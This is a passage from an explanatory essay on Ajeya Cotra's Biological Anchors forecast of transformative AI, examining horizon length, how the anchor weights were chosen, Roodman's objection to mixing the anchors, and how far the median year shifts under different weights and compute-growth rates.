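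On this estimate, the failure of meta-learning is compatible with Cotra's view, but other explanations also fit, such as gradient descent being bad at finding networks that learn. The failure does count against very short horizons for this kind of skill, because training with a one-minute horizon would have cost about $3 million, which several laboratories could have paid. Cotra used the same reasoning against the genome anchor.

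The one-hour horizon also falls in the medium range. Cotra thought meta-learning was the most likely reason a transformative model would need a long horizon, but in the one case she worked through, an hour was enough. The model would need a long horizon only if the skills that matter take months to judge.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra gave about as much space to reasons why researchers might manage with a shorter effective horizon. The simplest is that people can judge which actions serve long-term goals. Small children mostly act for immediate approval, but adults approve of homework and tooth-brushing, which bring benefits years later. Similarly, a network could learn to imitate experts or to do what human overseers rate highly. Its behaviour would then serve long-term goals even though it received each rating immediately. This works best if predicting the ratings is much easier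 than doing the task. A small network could then learn to predict them from a modest number of human judgements and replace the overseers while the large network trains.

A long decision can also be a chain of short ones. Someone deciding whether to sell a company might reason that the offer is good because it exceeds what the company is worth, and that the company would need many more customers to justify that price. Each step takes seconds. Researchers could train a network on such steps, string many of them together to reach a decision, and then train the network to produce the decision directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in roughly this way, by searching through many possible moves and then training its network to imitate the result.

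Some abilities may carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra training. A network that learned arithmetic on numbers up to a certain length might well find the general rules and then be able to add numbers of any length. People seem to have done something similar, since they make plans that span more than a generation even though natural selection worked one generation at a time.

Cotra also pointed out that the long-horizon part of a problem may be easy to learn. She imagined a simulated creature with a complicated body that earns a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. It has to learn how to walk, which is hard but has a horizon of about one step, and which way to go, which is simple but has a horizon of 10,000. If learning to walk takes N examples and learning the direction takes M, the average horizon is

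(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

With a million examples of walking and a hundred examples of direction, that comes to about two steps. DOTA may be a real case of this, if the program needed far fewer examples to learn passable strategy than to learn combat.

Finally, some valuable work has a natural horizon of hours or days. Venture capitalists evaluate one company after another, and lawyers, doctors and consultants often handle separate cases. In other work, the consequences take years to unfold but the worker acts only at the start. A network could then make its decision and stop, while a simulation that takes much less compute to run plays out what follows.

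Cotra thought that researchers with enough infrastructure and experience might combine several of these methods to bring the horizon down to a few subjective minutes. She found this more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, and wrote that a more accurate version of the model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. Her ranges describe what training would require with 2020 methods, so if methods for shortening horizons improve quickly, those ranges make the forecast too late. Her allowance for better algorithms covers some of this improvement, but it lowers the requirement by a steady factor each year and includes no adjustment specific to horizons.

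### When training mixes short and long tasks

A transformative model would have to learn skills with many different horizon lengths, but the calculation uses a single average, H. Cotra had encountered three views on what that average would be.

On one view, short horizons dominate because predicting what comes next in text or video gives a network feedback at every moment, and the concepts it learns that way transfer to almost everything else with little extra training. On another, long horizons dominate because a small share of the data must train long-horizon skills such as efficient learning. If 1% of the data has a one-year horizon, the average horizon is at least three and a half days.

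Cotra preferred to interpret the genome as measuring only how much long-horizon learning there is, which makes the genome anchor a special case of this. With her central values, about one data point in 30,000 would then have a horizon of around five years, and the average horizon would be about an hour and a half.

The intermediate view is that the amount of data decreases as the timescale grows. A fraction q goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. This is a simple way to model skills that transfer only partly from short tasks to long ones. Cotra applied it to timescales from one second to one billion seconds. With q = 0.2 the effective horizon is about 4.4 subjective years, and with q = 0.8 it is 15 subjective minutes.

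Her figures follow if there are ten timescales, each ten times longer than the one before, and all the remaining data goes to the longest. With q = 0.8, 80% of the data has a horizon of one second, 16% has ten seconds, 3.2% has a hundred, and so on. Only about one data point in two million has a horizon of a billion seconds, but these contribute 512 seconds to the average. The other timescales contribute 409, for a total of 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. With q = 0.2, more than 13% of the data has the longest horizon, which alone brings the average above four years.

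| Fraction q | Effective horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds |

The rows for 0.5 and 0.9 use the same arithmetic for values of q that Cotra did not report. Each timescale is ten times longer than the last but gets only 1 − q times as much data, so its contribution to the average changes by a factor of 10 × (1 − q). Below q = 0.9 this factor is more than one, so the longest tasks make up most of the average. The result varies so widely because a small change in q compounds nine times.

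Between q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, the effective horizon changes by a factor of 150,000, or just over five orders of magnitude. For a brain-sized network, that is the difference between about 8 × 10³⁸ FLOP and 5.5 × 10³³ FLOP. If each order of magnitude delays the date by about four years, as in the worked example of affordability, the guess at q can shift the date by around two decades. Nobody had measured q, and it isn't clear how to, since it describes the training of a model that does not exist.

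Cotra began the project leaning towards the view that long horizons dominate, but after thinking it over and talking to others she was "ultimately very uncertain" whether that was right. She said intuitions about this question seemed to be an important cause of disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

### Whether the horizon belongs to the task or the training

Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on AI alignment research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, disagreed about what the horizon describes. In an online discussion, Kokotajlo gave several reasons for expecting short horizons, including that GPT-3 had learned a great deal with a very short one. He also argued that the brain seems to update itself constantly, so a person's horizon might be about a second, and that might be all anyone needs.

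Shah replied that this was a "type error", because a horizon is a property of a task, and GPT-3 can do many tasks. He noted that GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time and had trained on 300 billion, which is over a hundred million passages of that length. Under Cotra's framework, GPT-3 should therefore do well at some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens, and its successes were no evidence that harder tasks have short horizons.

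Kokotajlo read Cotra's definition of horizon length as the number of subjective seconds per sample during training. Since a model has one training run, he thought it made more sense to assign a horizon to the model. Shah accepted that the definition allows this, and thought it did so because the report imagines training a model for a single transformative task, so that the task and the training have the same horizon. But he wanted horizon length to remain a property of the task. He argued that forecasters should expect human-level text summarization to arrive before a human-level personal assistant, and that horizon length is the only input in the formula that could plausibly explain the difference.

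Kokotajlo's reading is the right one for adding up FLOP, since training computation depends on the data the network processes, whatever tasks it later performs. But Shah has identified a real problem with it. Cotra's estimate of how many samples a network needs comes from comparatively easy tasks, such as predicting text. If H is only the average length of the training samples, it can be short even for a very hard task, so the formula would not account for the difficulty.

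They were closer on the practical question. Kokotajlo argued that a training run could have a short average horizon and still include plenty of long tasks. Shah agreed, and recalled that an important reason he put weight on short horizons was that most of the computation might go into predicting text, with only a little needed for a final stage of training on the long task that matters. Kokotajlo put 50% on the short-horizon anchor (seconds), 20% on the medium one (hours) and 10% on the long one (years), while Shah put 30%, 40% and 10%.

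### Trying to pin it down

Cotra had flagged the horizon for more research. In one attempt at this, Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the hypothesis, built into Cotra's formula, that training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. It treats the horizon as the length of the feedback loop in learning a task. Balancing a pole on a hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company can take months or years to give it, so the two tasks could be up to eight orders of magnitude apart.

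Some theory supports this. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, longer tasks are known to need proportionally more samples, because it becomes harder to work out which action earned the reward. But the theory assumes fairly direct training on the task. Epoch points out that researchers can first train a network on a related task, or on a series of gradually harder versions, and do most of the training at short horizons. Using the final task's length in the formula would then overestimate the training needed. A better estimate might split training into phases and give each its own horizon, but the researcher had not tested this.

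Measuring the horizon of a real task is also very hard. It would take careful experiments on how performance changes with data and network size, and Epoch thinks even leading laboratories had probably got many such measurements wrong. Estimating the horizon by reasoning about the task instead tends to give figures that are too long. For example, a person learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback well before the yearly results, but nobody knows how to break the job into shorter parts or how much each part matters.

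The researcher called his conclusion weak and did not reject the hypothesis. He thought trying to improve on Cotra's three broad ranges was probably not worth the effort, and that forecasters should perhaps lean towards the shorter ranges because researchers had so often turned long problems into short ones.

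## How were the weights on the anchors chosen?

Cotra's calculation uses three ranges for the horizon length H at once, so there is no single value of H to change. A forecaster who expects researchers to shorten horizons has to move weight from the long-horizon anchor to the medium or short one. Cotra set the weights at the end of Part 3 of her report, starting with the anchor that requires the most compute and working down.

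### What a weight stands for

Each weight is the probability that the minimum computation needed to train a transformative model, with 2020 algorithms, is roughly what one anchor predicts. An anchor can therefore get a small weight even if the training run it describes would very probably succeed. For example, if a horizon of seconds is enough, a run with a one-year horizon might also work, but it would use about a million times more computation than necessary.

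Cotra would count an anchor as right if researchers trained a transformative model with an amount of computation well inside its range, even if their method looked nothing like the one she had sketched for it. The weights therefore reflect her beliefs about the amount of computation needed more than about the method.

### Evolution's total or less: 90%

Cotra first estimated a chance of about 90% that the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI, assuming that researchers had the right data and simulated environments. That is a large assumption, since evolution took place across a whole planet.

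Her main evidence was how little computation existing programs had used. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to develop abilities such as recognising objects and controlling a body, and machine learning had made substantial progress on both with vastly less computation. She estimates here that all our ancestors alive at one time used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second in total, though she uses 10²⁵ for the anchor itself. AlphaStar's entire training run used about 10²³ FLOP, which equals a thirtieth of a second of evolution at the first rate and a hundredth at the second. If machine learning were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish.

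The comparison makes AlphaStar look better than it is, because AlphaStar can only play StarCraft, whereas even a simple animal has to feed itself and avoid being eaten. But Cotra's claim holds even if only a small part of the gap is real. The evolution anchor would be too low only if machine learning were worse than natural selection at finding intelligence, and natural selection was very wasteful.

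She also argued that experts have little basis for being sure such a run would fail. It would use almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anybody could reasonably afford in 2020, enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of the time on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. Most experts never consider a run of that size. Someone very pessimistic about machine learning could accept the evolution anchor and stay pessimistic, because nobody could pay for the run.

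This is a good argument against confidence that the run would fail, but it does little to show that the run would succeed. If nobody has thought seriously about a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP, that could equally be a reason to stay near 50%. The 90% therefore has to depend mostly on the evidence about efficiency. Cotra could accept a 25% chance that every anchor is too low, but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

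### The long-horizon figure or less: 80%

Cotra called the division of the 90% among the six anchors "more debatable and dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She then estimated the chance that the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model.

Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It assumes that researchers scale up a 2020 design, that the network must learn how to learn over a horizon of several months or years, and that researchers find no shortcut.

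Cotra thought that if the true requirement were larger than this, it would probably be for one of two reasons. Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the network worse, so it might never reach a transformative network that exists elsewhere. Or it might work, but only with a network many orders of magnitude larger than the brain or with far more than about ten examples per parameter.

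She saw no strong reason to be confident in either problem. Gradient descent had already produced networks with many useful abilities, including language, which many transformative tasks would need. Meta-learning had produced weak results, but she thought the small size of the networks could explain them. Her framework implied that the networks of the time should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she found compatible with what she saw. This is a weak test because there is no common scale for comparing a language model with a mouse.

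Cotra put a combined weight of about 80% on the anchors other than evolution. She could see how somebody might choose a figure closer to one third, but not one much lower. A reader who chose one third and kept her 90% total for all the anchors would have to put about 57% on the evolution anchor, compared with her 10%. If the reader also used the alternative 25% probability that the requirements exceed every anchor, that weight would be about 42%.

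### Dividing the rest

An anchor that requires less compute than the long-horizon one can be right only if one of the default assumptions is wrong. Cotra assigned a weight to each of these anchors.

She gave the lifetime anchor 5%, partly because models need a lot of data and the anchor had lost probability in the affordability cut. She also thought it conflicted with the economy of 2020. If a requirement near one lifetime's computation were right, investors were greatly undervaluing AI companies and the inputs to AI research. The yearly value added by machine learning would have to jump very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, taking the world's growth rate from 3% to 30% with nothing in between. She expected to see more signs of such a change beforehand, though she did not think that markets are always efficient or that technology always advances smoothly.

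Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20% because shortcuts such as human ratings might be possible, and because several researchers thought that learning to predict what happens next might take up most of the computation needed for training.

Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%, mainly because she found the genome's size a somewhat plausible guide to how much of the training needs a long horizon, but not much better than other guides.

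Cotra considered the medium-horizon anchor the most likely and gave it 30%. If learning to learn would by default have a horizon of several months, the available shortcuts would have to shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, and by five or six to reach the short range. She also felt that a model trained on tasks lasting hours or days should be able to do more impactful work than one trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes.

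Cotra set the other weights by subtraction instead of estimating each one separately. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors add up to 35%, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. This left 15 points of her 80% for the long-horizon anchor and the last 10 points of her 90% for the evolution anchor.

| Anchor | Weight | Running total | How Cotra arrived at the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
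| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | Direct estimate |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 25% | Direct estimate |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | Direct estimate |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 65% | Direct estimate |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 80% | What remained of the 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | What remained of the 90% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | Direct estimate |

This explains why the long-horizon anchor, her default view, has only half the weight of the medium-horizon anchor. She thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon amount would be enough and 65% likely that a smaller amount would be, which left 15% for the long horizon. Any change in four other guesses would therefore change the long-horizon weight. If she had given the medium horizon 35% instead of 30%, the long horizon would have lost a third of its weight.

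### Two versions of the weights

Epoch AI's visual summary gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's report. The medium horizon still has 30%, and the other anchors' weights are also unchanged. The swap moves five percentage points of probability up by about six orders of magnitude.

Cotra writes that the three anchors requiring the least compute total about 35%, which supports a weight of 20% for the short horizon. With Epoch AI's figures, they would total 30%. For the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, using Cotra's public spreadsheet as a template. The weights in her copy are also 20%, 30% and 15%.

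Epoch AI may have swapped the two numbers by mistake, although Cotra gave detailed feedback on its summary. Or it may have used a different draft. When Rohin Shah summarized the report for the Alignment Newsletter, he warned that its numbers were still changing and that the ones he quoted might already be out of date. The 20/30/15 version is better supported.

The tournament did not provide an independent check on the weights, which remained Cotra's judgement alone. Hadshar could compare forecasters' answers with Cotra's inputs on chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but took many of the other inputs as given.

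### What the 10% for "none of these" does

If the requirement exceeds every anchor, the framework cannot estimate by how much. Cotra drew an arbitrary seventh curve on her graph to represent this case, because her plotting software always scales the total area to one and would otherwise have enlarged the six anchors' curves to fill the gap. The position of the seventh curve does not affect the dates.

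Cotra put 10% on "none of these" and assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeded every anchor, an assumption she called "somewhat conservative". This caps the probability of TAI by 2100 at 90% and moves the median later. Half of the total probability has to come from the anchors' 90 points, so the median year is the one in which an affordable training run covers about 56% of the anchors' combined distribution. With 25% on "none of these", it would have to cover 67%.

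The assumption is conservative because better algorithms might bring even a very large requirement within reach by the 2090s, and because somebody might find another route to TAI. Cotra's spreadsheet can allow for this, since it has separate cells for the "none of these" share in 2025 and in 2100. In the working copy from the tournament comparison, these are 10% and 3%, which would raise the ceiling in 2100 to 97%. The 90% ceiling follows what she wrote in Part 3.

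The 10% is also less than the probability her mixture gives to requirements above 10⁴¹ FLOP. Half of the evolution anchor's distribution lies above its median, which adds another five points, so the total is at least 15%.

The 10% concerns only how much computation training takes, so it doesn't account for wars, pandemics or a collapse of the world economy. Some forecasters have used the weights to allow for such events anyway. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* presents one forecaster's weights and describes the exact numbers as "not that meaningful", because he had adjusted them for disruptions and unknowns that the model leaves out. His final distribution may still be reasonable, but his weight on an anchor can't be read as the probability that the anchor is right.

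### Roodman's objection to combining the anchors this way

David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, questioned whether the anchors should have been mixed at all. He reviewed an early version of Biological Anchors in April 2020. A 2022 forum post, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, reproduces his summary.

He called Cotra's approach "ecumenical" because it gives some probability to several frameworks that contradict one another under her preferred parameter values. He thought this was pragmatic and humble but argued that it throws away information. In principle, all the frameworks estimate the computation needed for TAI, so they should agree, but the calculation never requires them to.

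If the anchors are several uncertain measurements of one quantity, Roodman wrote, the Bayesian way to combine them is to multiply their probability distributions point by point and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. Cotra instead used a mixture. When both distributions are normal, or bell-shaped, the product is normal too. Its mean is

(m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. The more certain estimate counts for more. If one standard deviation is half the other, that estimate gets four times the influence.

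When the estimates are far apart, their product can peak in a region that is very unlikely under both. Roodman found this odd, but explained that the peak is the least unlikely value given both pieces of evidence. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, and perhaps end up with a single framework, rather than multiply the estimates mechanically.

His own attempt has two levels of training. At the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters, as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, AI researchers try out different designs, as evolution produced different animals. Each full run at the lower level is one step at the upper level. In this scheme the lifetime and evolution anchors are no longer alternatives, because a lifetime corresponds to a single run and evolution to the whole search.

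Suppose a single run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute of one human lifetime, and researchers must try a million designs. The total is then 10³⁰ FLOP. Researchers might be able to estimate the number of designs from their own experience, which is an advantage over choosing weights by intuition. But the number would still be a guess, and the answer would depend on it just as it depends on the weights. One project also might not have to supply the compute for the whole search, since researchers at many organisations test designs and share what they find.

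### What mixing and multiplying do to the same two estimates

The lifetime and evolution anchors have median estimates of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP for the computation needed for transformative AI. Suppose each anchor is a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 2, and each has a weight of one half.

| | Mixture | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Separate humps at 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ | One peak near 3 × 10³⁴ |
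| Probability within a factor of ten of 10²⁸ | 19% | 0.005% |
| Probability within a factor of ten of 3 × 10³⁴ | 0.3% | 52% |
| Probability within a factor of ten of 10⁴¹ | 19% | 0.005% |
| Standard deviation | 6.8 OOM | 1.4 OOM |

Multiplying the two estimates treats both as sound, however far apart they are. The product is narrower than either estimate, and would be just as narrow if the two had agreed exactly. With these error bars, two sound measurements of the same quantity would differ by thirteen orders of magnitude only a few times in a million, so it is reasonable to conclude that at least one estimate is wrong.

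A weakness of the mixture is that its median, also about 3 × 10³⁴, depends heavily on the weights. Moving five percentage points of weight from 10⁴¹ to 10²⁸ would lower the median by nearly four orders of magnitude, to about 5 × 10³⁰. Cotra's median is much more stable because the genome and medium-horizon anchors, which together have 40% of the weight, fill the middle of her full mixture.

Her distributions are also wider than those in the example, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude for both the lifetime and evolution anchors. With a standard deviation of 5, the mixture's two peaks nearly merge, and the lowest point between them is about 83% as high as the peaks. Two sound measurements would then differ by thirteen orders of magnitude about one time in fifteen, so a gap that large no longer shows that either is wrong.

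### When each method is right

Multiplying distributions is right when each is trustworthy and comes from separate evidence about the same quantity. If two laboratories weigh the same sample with different instruments, multiplying their results should give a more precise answer than either alone. Mixing is right when the distributions describe rival possibilities and only one can be true. If a friend is arriving on either the nine o'clock train or the five o'clock train, mixing predicts that she will arrive around nine or around five, while multiplying predicts one o'clock, when there is no train.

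Several readers in the discussion of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* thought Cotra's anchors were like the trains. One argued that she was estimating the chance that the first achievable TAI would look like one anchor or another, and that short-horizon and long-horizon training cannot both describe it. That reader thought multiplying would make sense only if the anchors were different sources of information about what TAI requires. Another suggested that her method could count as Bayesian model averaging, a standard way to combine competing models' predictions, weighting each by the probability that the model is right.

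Another reader suggested starting from what TAI needs. TAI would arrive when the first of several thresholds is met if any one is enough, or when the last is met if all are necessary. Cotra's weights already allow for the first case, because they concern the smallest amount of compute that would work.

The readers are clearly right about the three neural-network anchors, because the ranges of H do not overlap. No horizon is both under 17 minutes and over 12 days, so multiplying the three distributions of H would leave no possible value. The weights of 20%, 30% and 15% are a rough probability distribution over one unknown number, and adding is the ordinary way to combine them. These three anchors have 65 of the 90 percentage points of weight.

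Roodman's objection is stronger for the other 25 points, on the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors. Cotra could have divided the evolution anchor by how much more efficient than evolution she expected researchers to be. One reader defended leaving it at its full total because she meant it as a hypothesis and a soft upper bound, not her considered estimate. But she did adjust the lifetime anchor in a similar way. The anchors are therefore a mix of rival hypotheses and corrected estimates of the same thing, and a weight does not mean quite the same for each.

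Even so, multiplying all six anchors would be a mistake. Five of them use the same estimate of the brain's speed, so the product would count that evidence five times and look far too certain. Roodman's advice to ask why the anchors disagree is still useful without the multiplication. The lifetime and evolution totals differ so much because the evolution total includes the entire search that produced the human brain and the lifetime total includes none of it. Weighting the two can't determine how much of that search researchers would have to repeat.

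## How far does the median year move when the weights or the horizon change?

The median year depends on the halfway point of the combined distribution, which can be estimated by hand from Cotra's weights. The three anchors that need less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor has 30%. The remaining 35% is split between the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these", which has 10%. If the anchors' ranges did not overlap, the halfway point would be the medium-horizon anchor's median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With the prices, budgets and algorithms of the earlier worked example, a project could first afford this much compute in 2049. Cotra's spreadsheet gives a median of 2052.

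A median depends on how much weight lies on each side of it, not on how far away that weight is. Cotra's median would have been the same if she had put the evolution anchor at 10⁵¹ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

Astral Codex Ten calls the combination of anchors a weighted average. On a log scale, the weighted average of the six medians is about 3.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, almost the same as the halfway point. Unlike the halfway point, though, the average would rise more than tenfold if the evolution anchor moved to 10⁵¹ FLOP, which would make the forecast almost five years later.

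### Letting the anchors overlap

The anchors do overlap, because each one covers a wide range of compute. A better approximation treats each anchor as a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude and adds up the share of each curve that a project can afford:

P(x) = Σ wᵢ × Φ((x − mᵢ) / sᵢ)

Here x is the affordable compute in orders of magnitude, wᵢ is an anchor's weight, mᵢ its median and sᵢ its standard deviation. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

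Cotra used a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude for the lifetime and evolution anchors. For the other four, a fitted value of 3 gives results close to hers, although her actual curves are skewed in places and narrower for the genome anchor.

About 91% of the short-horizon anchor's probability falls at or below 10³⁵ FLOP, which contributes 18 of its 20 percentage points of weight. The medium-horizon anchor contributes 17 of its 30, the genome anchor 7 of its 10, and the lifetime anchor nearly all of its 5. The long-horizon and evolution anchors add about 3.5 between them. The total is 50%, so the median requirement is about 10³⁵ FLOP, which a project could first afford in 2051.

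Karnofsky's estimate in Cold Takes gives a rough check on that figure. He put the cost of training a transformative model with the technology of the time at "a million trillion dollars", which would buy 10³⁵ FLOP at Cotra's price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

The table compares the approximation with Cotra's best guess. Her figure for 2036 comes from *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum that collects several of her results.

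| | Approximation | Cotra's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 8% |
| Chance by 2036 | 18% | 18% |
| Chance by 2050 | 49% | 47% |
| Chance by 2100 | 76% | 78% |
| Median year | 2051 | 2052 |

The match is close enough to compare sets of weights, but individual dates could be off by several years. The worked example halves the compute requirement every three years from 2025 for every anchor. Cotra halved it every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total reduction at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Recalculating by hand with her two-year figure, counted from 2020, moves the medium-horizon anchor's date from 2049 to 2044 and changes the other anchors' dates by two years or less.

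### Moving weight between horizons

In the next table, only the weights on the three neural-network anchors change, and they always add up to 65%. The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors and "none of these" keep Cotra's weights. All results are approximate.

| Weights (short / medium / long) | Median requirement (FLOP) | Median year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: 20 / 30 / 15 | 9 × 10³⁴ | 2051 | 18% |
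| Short and long swapped: 15 / 30 / 20 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 2053 | 16% |
| 15 points moved from long to short: 35 / 30 / 0 | 4 × 10³³ | 2045 | 25% |
| All on short: 65 / 0 / 0 | 1.5 × 10³² | 2040 | 35% |
| All on medium: 0 / 65 / 0 | 10³⁵ | 2051 | 12% |
| All on long: 0 / 0 / 65 | 10³⁸ | 2064 | 6% |

The second row uses the weights printed in Epoch AI's summary, and the difference between the two published versions moves the median by only about two years.

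Moving 15 percentage points of weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor has more effect, making the median about six years earlier. Near the median, each order of magnitude of compute contains about eight percentage points of probability, so moving eight points from above the median to below it would lower the median by one order of magnitude, or about four years. The 15-point change in weight moves only about 11 points of probability across the median, because some of the long-horizon curve was already below the median and some of the short-horizon curve is above it.

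The last three rows cover the full range of views on horizon length. Someone sure that training needs only seconds or minutes of experience to judge a change gets a median of 2040, and someone sure that it needs months or years gets 2064. The choice of horizon alone therefore moves the median by 24 years, even with a quarter of the weight still on the other three anchors.

Actual disagreements over the weights span less of that range. Daniel Kokotajlo's weights give a median of about 2043 if the 20% he left for everything else is split in the same proportions as Cotra's weights. Rohin Shah's give about 2047 on the same assumption.

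If the weights stayed the same but the horizons in all three ranges were ten times shorter, the median would come a little over three years sooner. If the horizons were a thousand times shorter, it would come about nine years sooner, in 2042.

### The weights outside the neural networks

Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes that the neural-network anchors mostly determine the report's combined timeline. They have 65 of the 90 points of weight, and in the approximation they account for nearly four fifths of the probability near the median.

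Some of the other weights matter more than their size suggests, especially the 10% for "none of these". Raising it to 25%, Cotra's alternative figure, and shrinking the six anchors' weights in proportion moves the median from 2051 to about 2057. Removing it moves the median to about 2048. The biological comparisons provide no information about what this weight should be.

Her other alternative moves the median further, to around 2070. It puts a third of the weight, instead of 80%, on the anchors below evolution and raises the evolution anchor's weight to 57%.

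The evolution anchor's position still matters very little at Cotra's own weight of 10%. Moving it to 10⁵¹ FLOP delays the median by about seven months in the approximation. The median moves at all only because about a tenth of the anchor's wide curve had been below it.

### From orders of magnitude to years

All these dates depend on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor g each year, then

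years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(g).

Neighbouring horizon ranges are three orders of magnitude apart. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, while the actual rate in Epoch's data was 10.7-fold. The worked example implies slower growth, about 2.4-fold a year until spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and 1.7-fold afterwards. The 3.6-fold rate may include the rapid increase in spending that Cotra expected before 2025.

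| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Years for three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 2.4-fold | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 | 13 |

The same disagreement about horizons can therefore move the median year by three years or by thirteen. Cotra's forecast was sensitive to the horizon partly because she expected growth in available compute to slow just as the medium-horizon anchor became attainable.

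Alexander argued that the differences between the horizon anchors matter little given the twelve orders of magnitude between the AI of 2020 and the goal, at least compared with algorithmic progress. That is reasonable at the 10.7-fold annual growth that followed Cotra's forecast, where the seven orders of magnitude between her short- and long-horizon medians take about seven years. With her own inputs, they take 27 years, so the horizon mattered a great deal in the forecast she published.

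### The date each anchor gives alone

Cotra's report plots a separate probability curve for each anchor. Karnofsky reproduced the chart and concluded that transformative AI this century was very likely under nearly all the anchors. The dates below are hand estimates of when a project could afford each anchor's median requirement, assuming that anchor has all the weight.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | First affordable |
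|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 2037 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2045 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 2064 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | After 2100 |

The first three orders of magnitude of training compute, from the lifetime anchor to the short-horizon anchor, take eight years. The three and a half from the medium-horizon anchor to the long-horizon anchor take fifteen years, because budgets have stopped growing quickly by then.

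The evolution anchor's training run is only slightly too expensive by 2100. By then the price of compute has stopped falling and the largest budget is about $2 trillion, which buys about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra allowed better algorithms to reduce this anchor's requirement by five orders of magnitude, to 10³⁶ FLOP, so the run would cost between four and five times too much. A slightly higher limit on spending, hardware improvement or algorithmic progress would make it affordable, so "after 2100" is much less certain than the other entries.

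With Epoch AI's rounded short and long medians, those two dates would be 2040 and 2060. The combined median would not change, because the short anchor moves up as much as the long one moves down.

### Do the anchors cancel out?

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the estimate. He is right about the median. With 90% on the medium-horizon anchor and 10% still on "none of these", the approximation gives 2051, the same as with all six anchors.

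Each row below shows the result of removing one anchor and scaling up the weights of the others in proportion until they again add up to 90%.

| Anchor removed | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Lifetime | 2052 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 2055 |
| Genome | 2052 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2051 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2049 |

Removing any one anchor moves the median year by at most about four years. Removing the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, does not change it at all. The weight on the other five falls about evenly on either side of the same year, and the genome anchor helps keep the median there because its median compute requirement is only a factor of ten lower than the medium-horizon anchor's.

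The median would be near 2050 with the medium-horizon anchor alone, with all six anchors, or with every anchor except the medium-horizon one. This apparent robustness depends on Cotra's weights, which happened to put 35 points on each side of that anchor. If a reader moves 15 points from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor, 50 points are below the medium-horizon anchor and 20 above, so the two sides no longer balance.

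Alexander was unsure whether the anchors balanced because the method worked as intended or by luck. The case for luck is fairly strong, since nothing in the biology requires the evolution total to be as far above the medium-horizon figure as the lifetime total is below it. It is also hard to tell from the result whether the medium-horizon anchor is a good estimate, because the other anchors can agree with it on average without any of them being evidence for it.

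### The chance of an early date

Alexander's claim fails for early dates. With only the medium-horizon anchor, the chance of an affordable transformative model by 2036 falls from 18% to about 9%. The chance by 2030 falls from 8% to about 2%.

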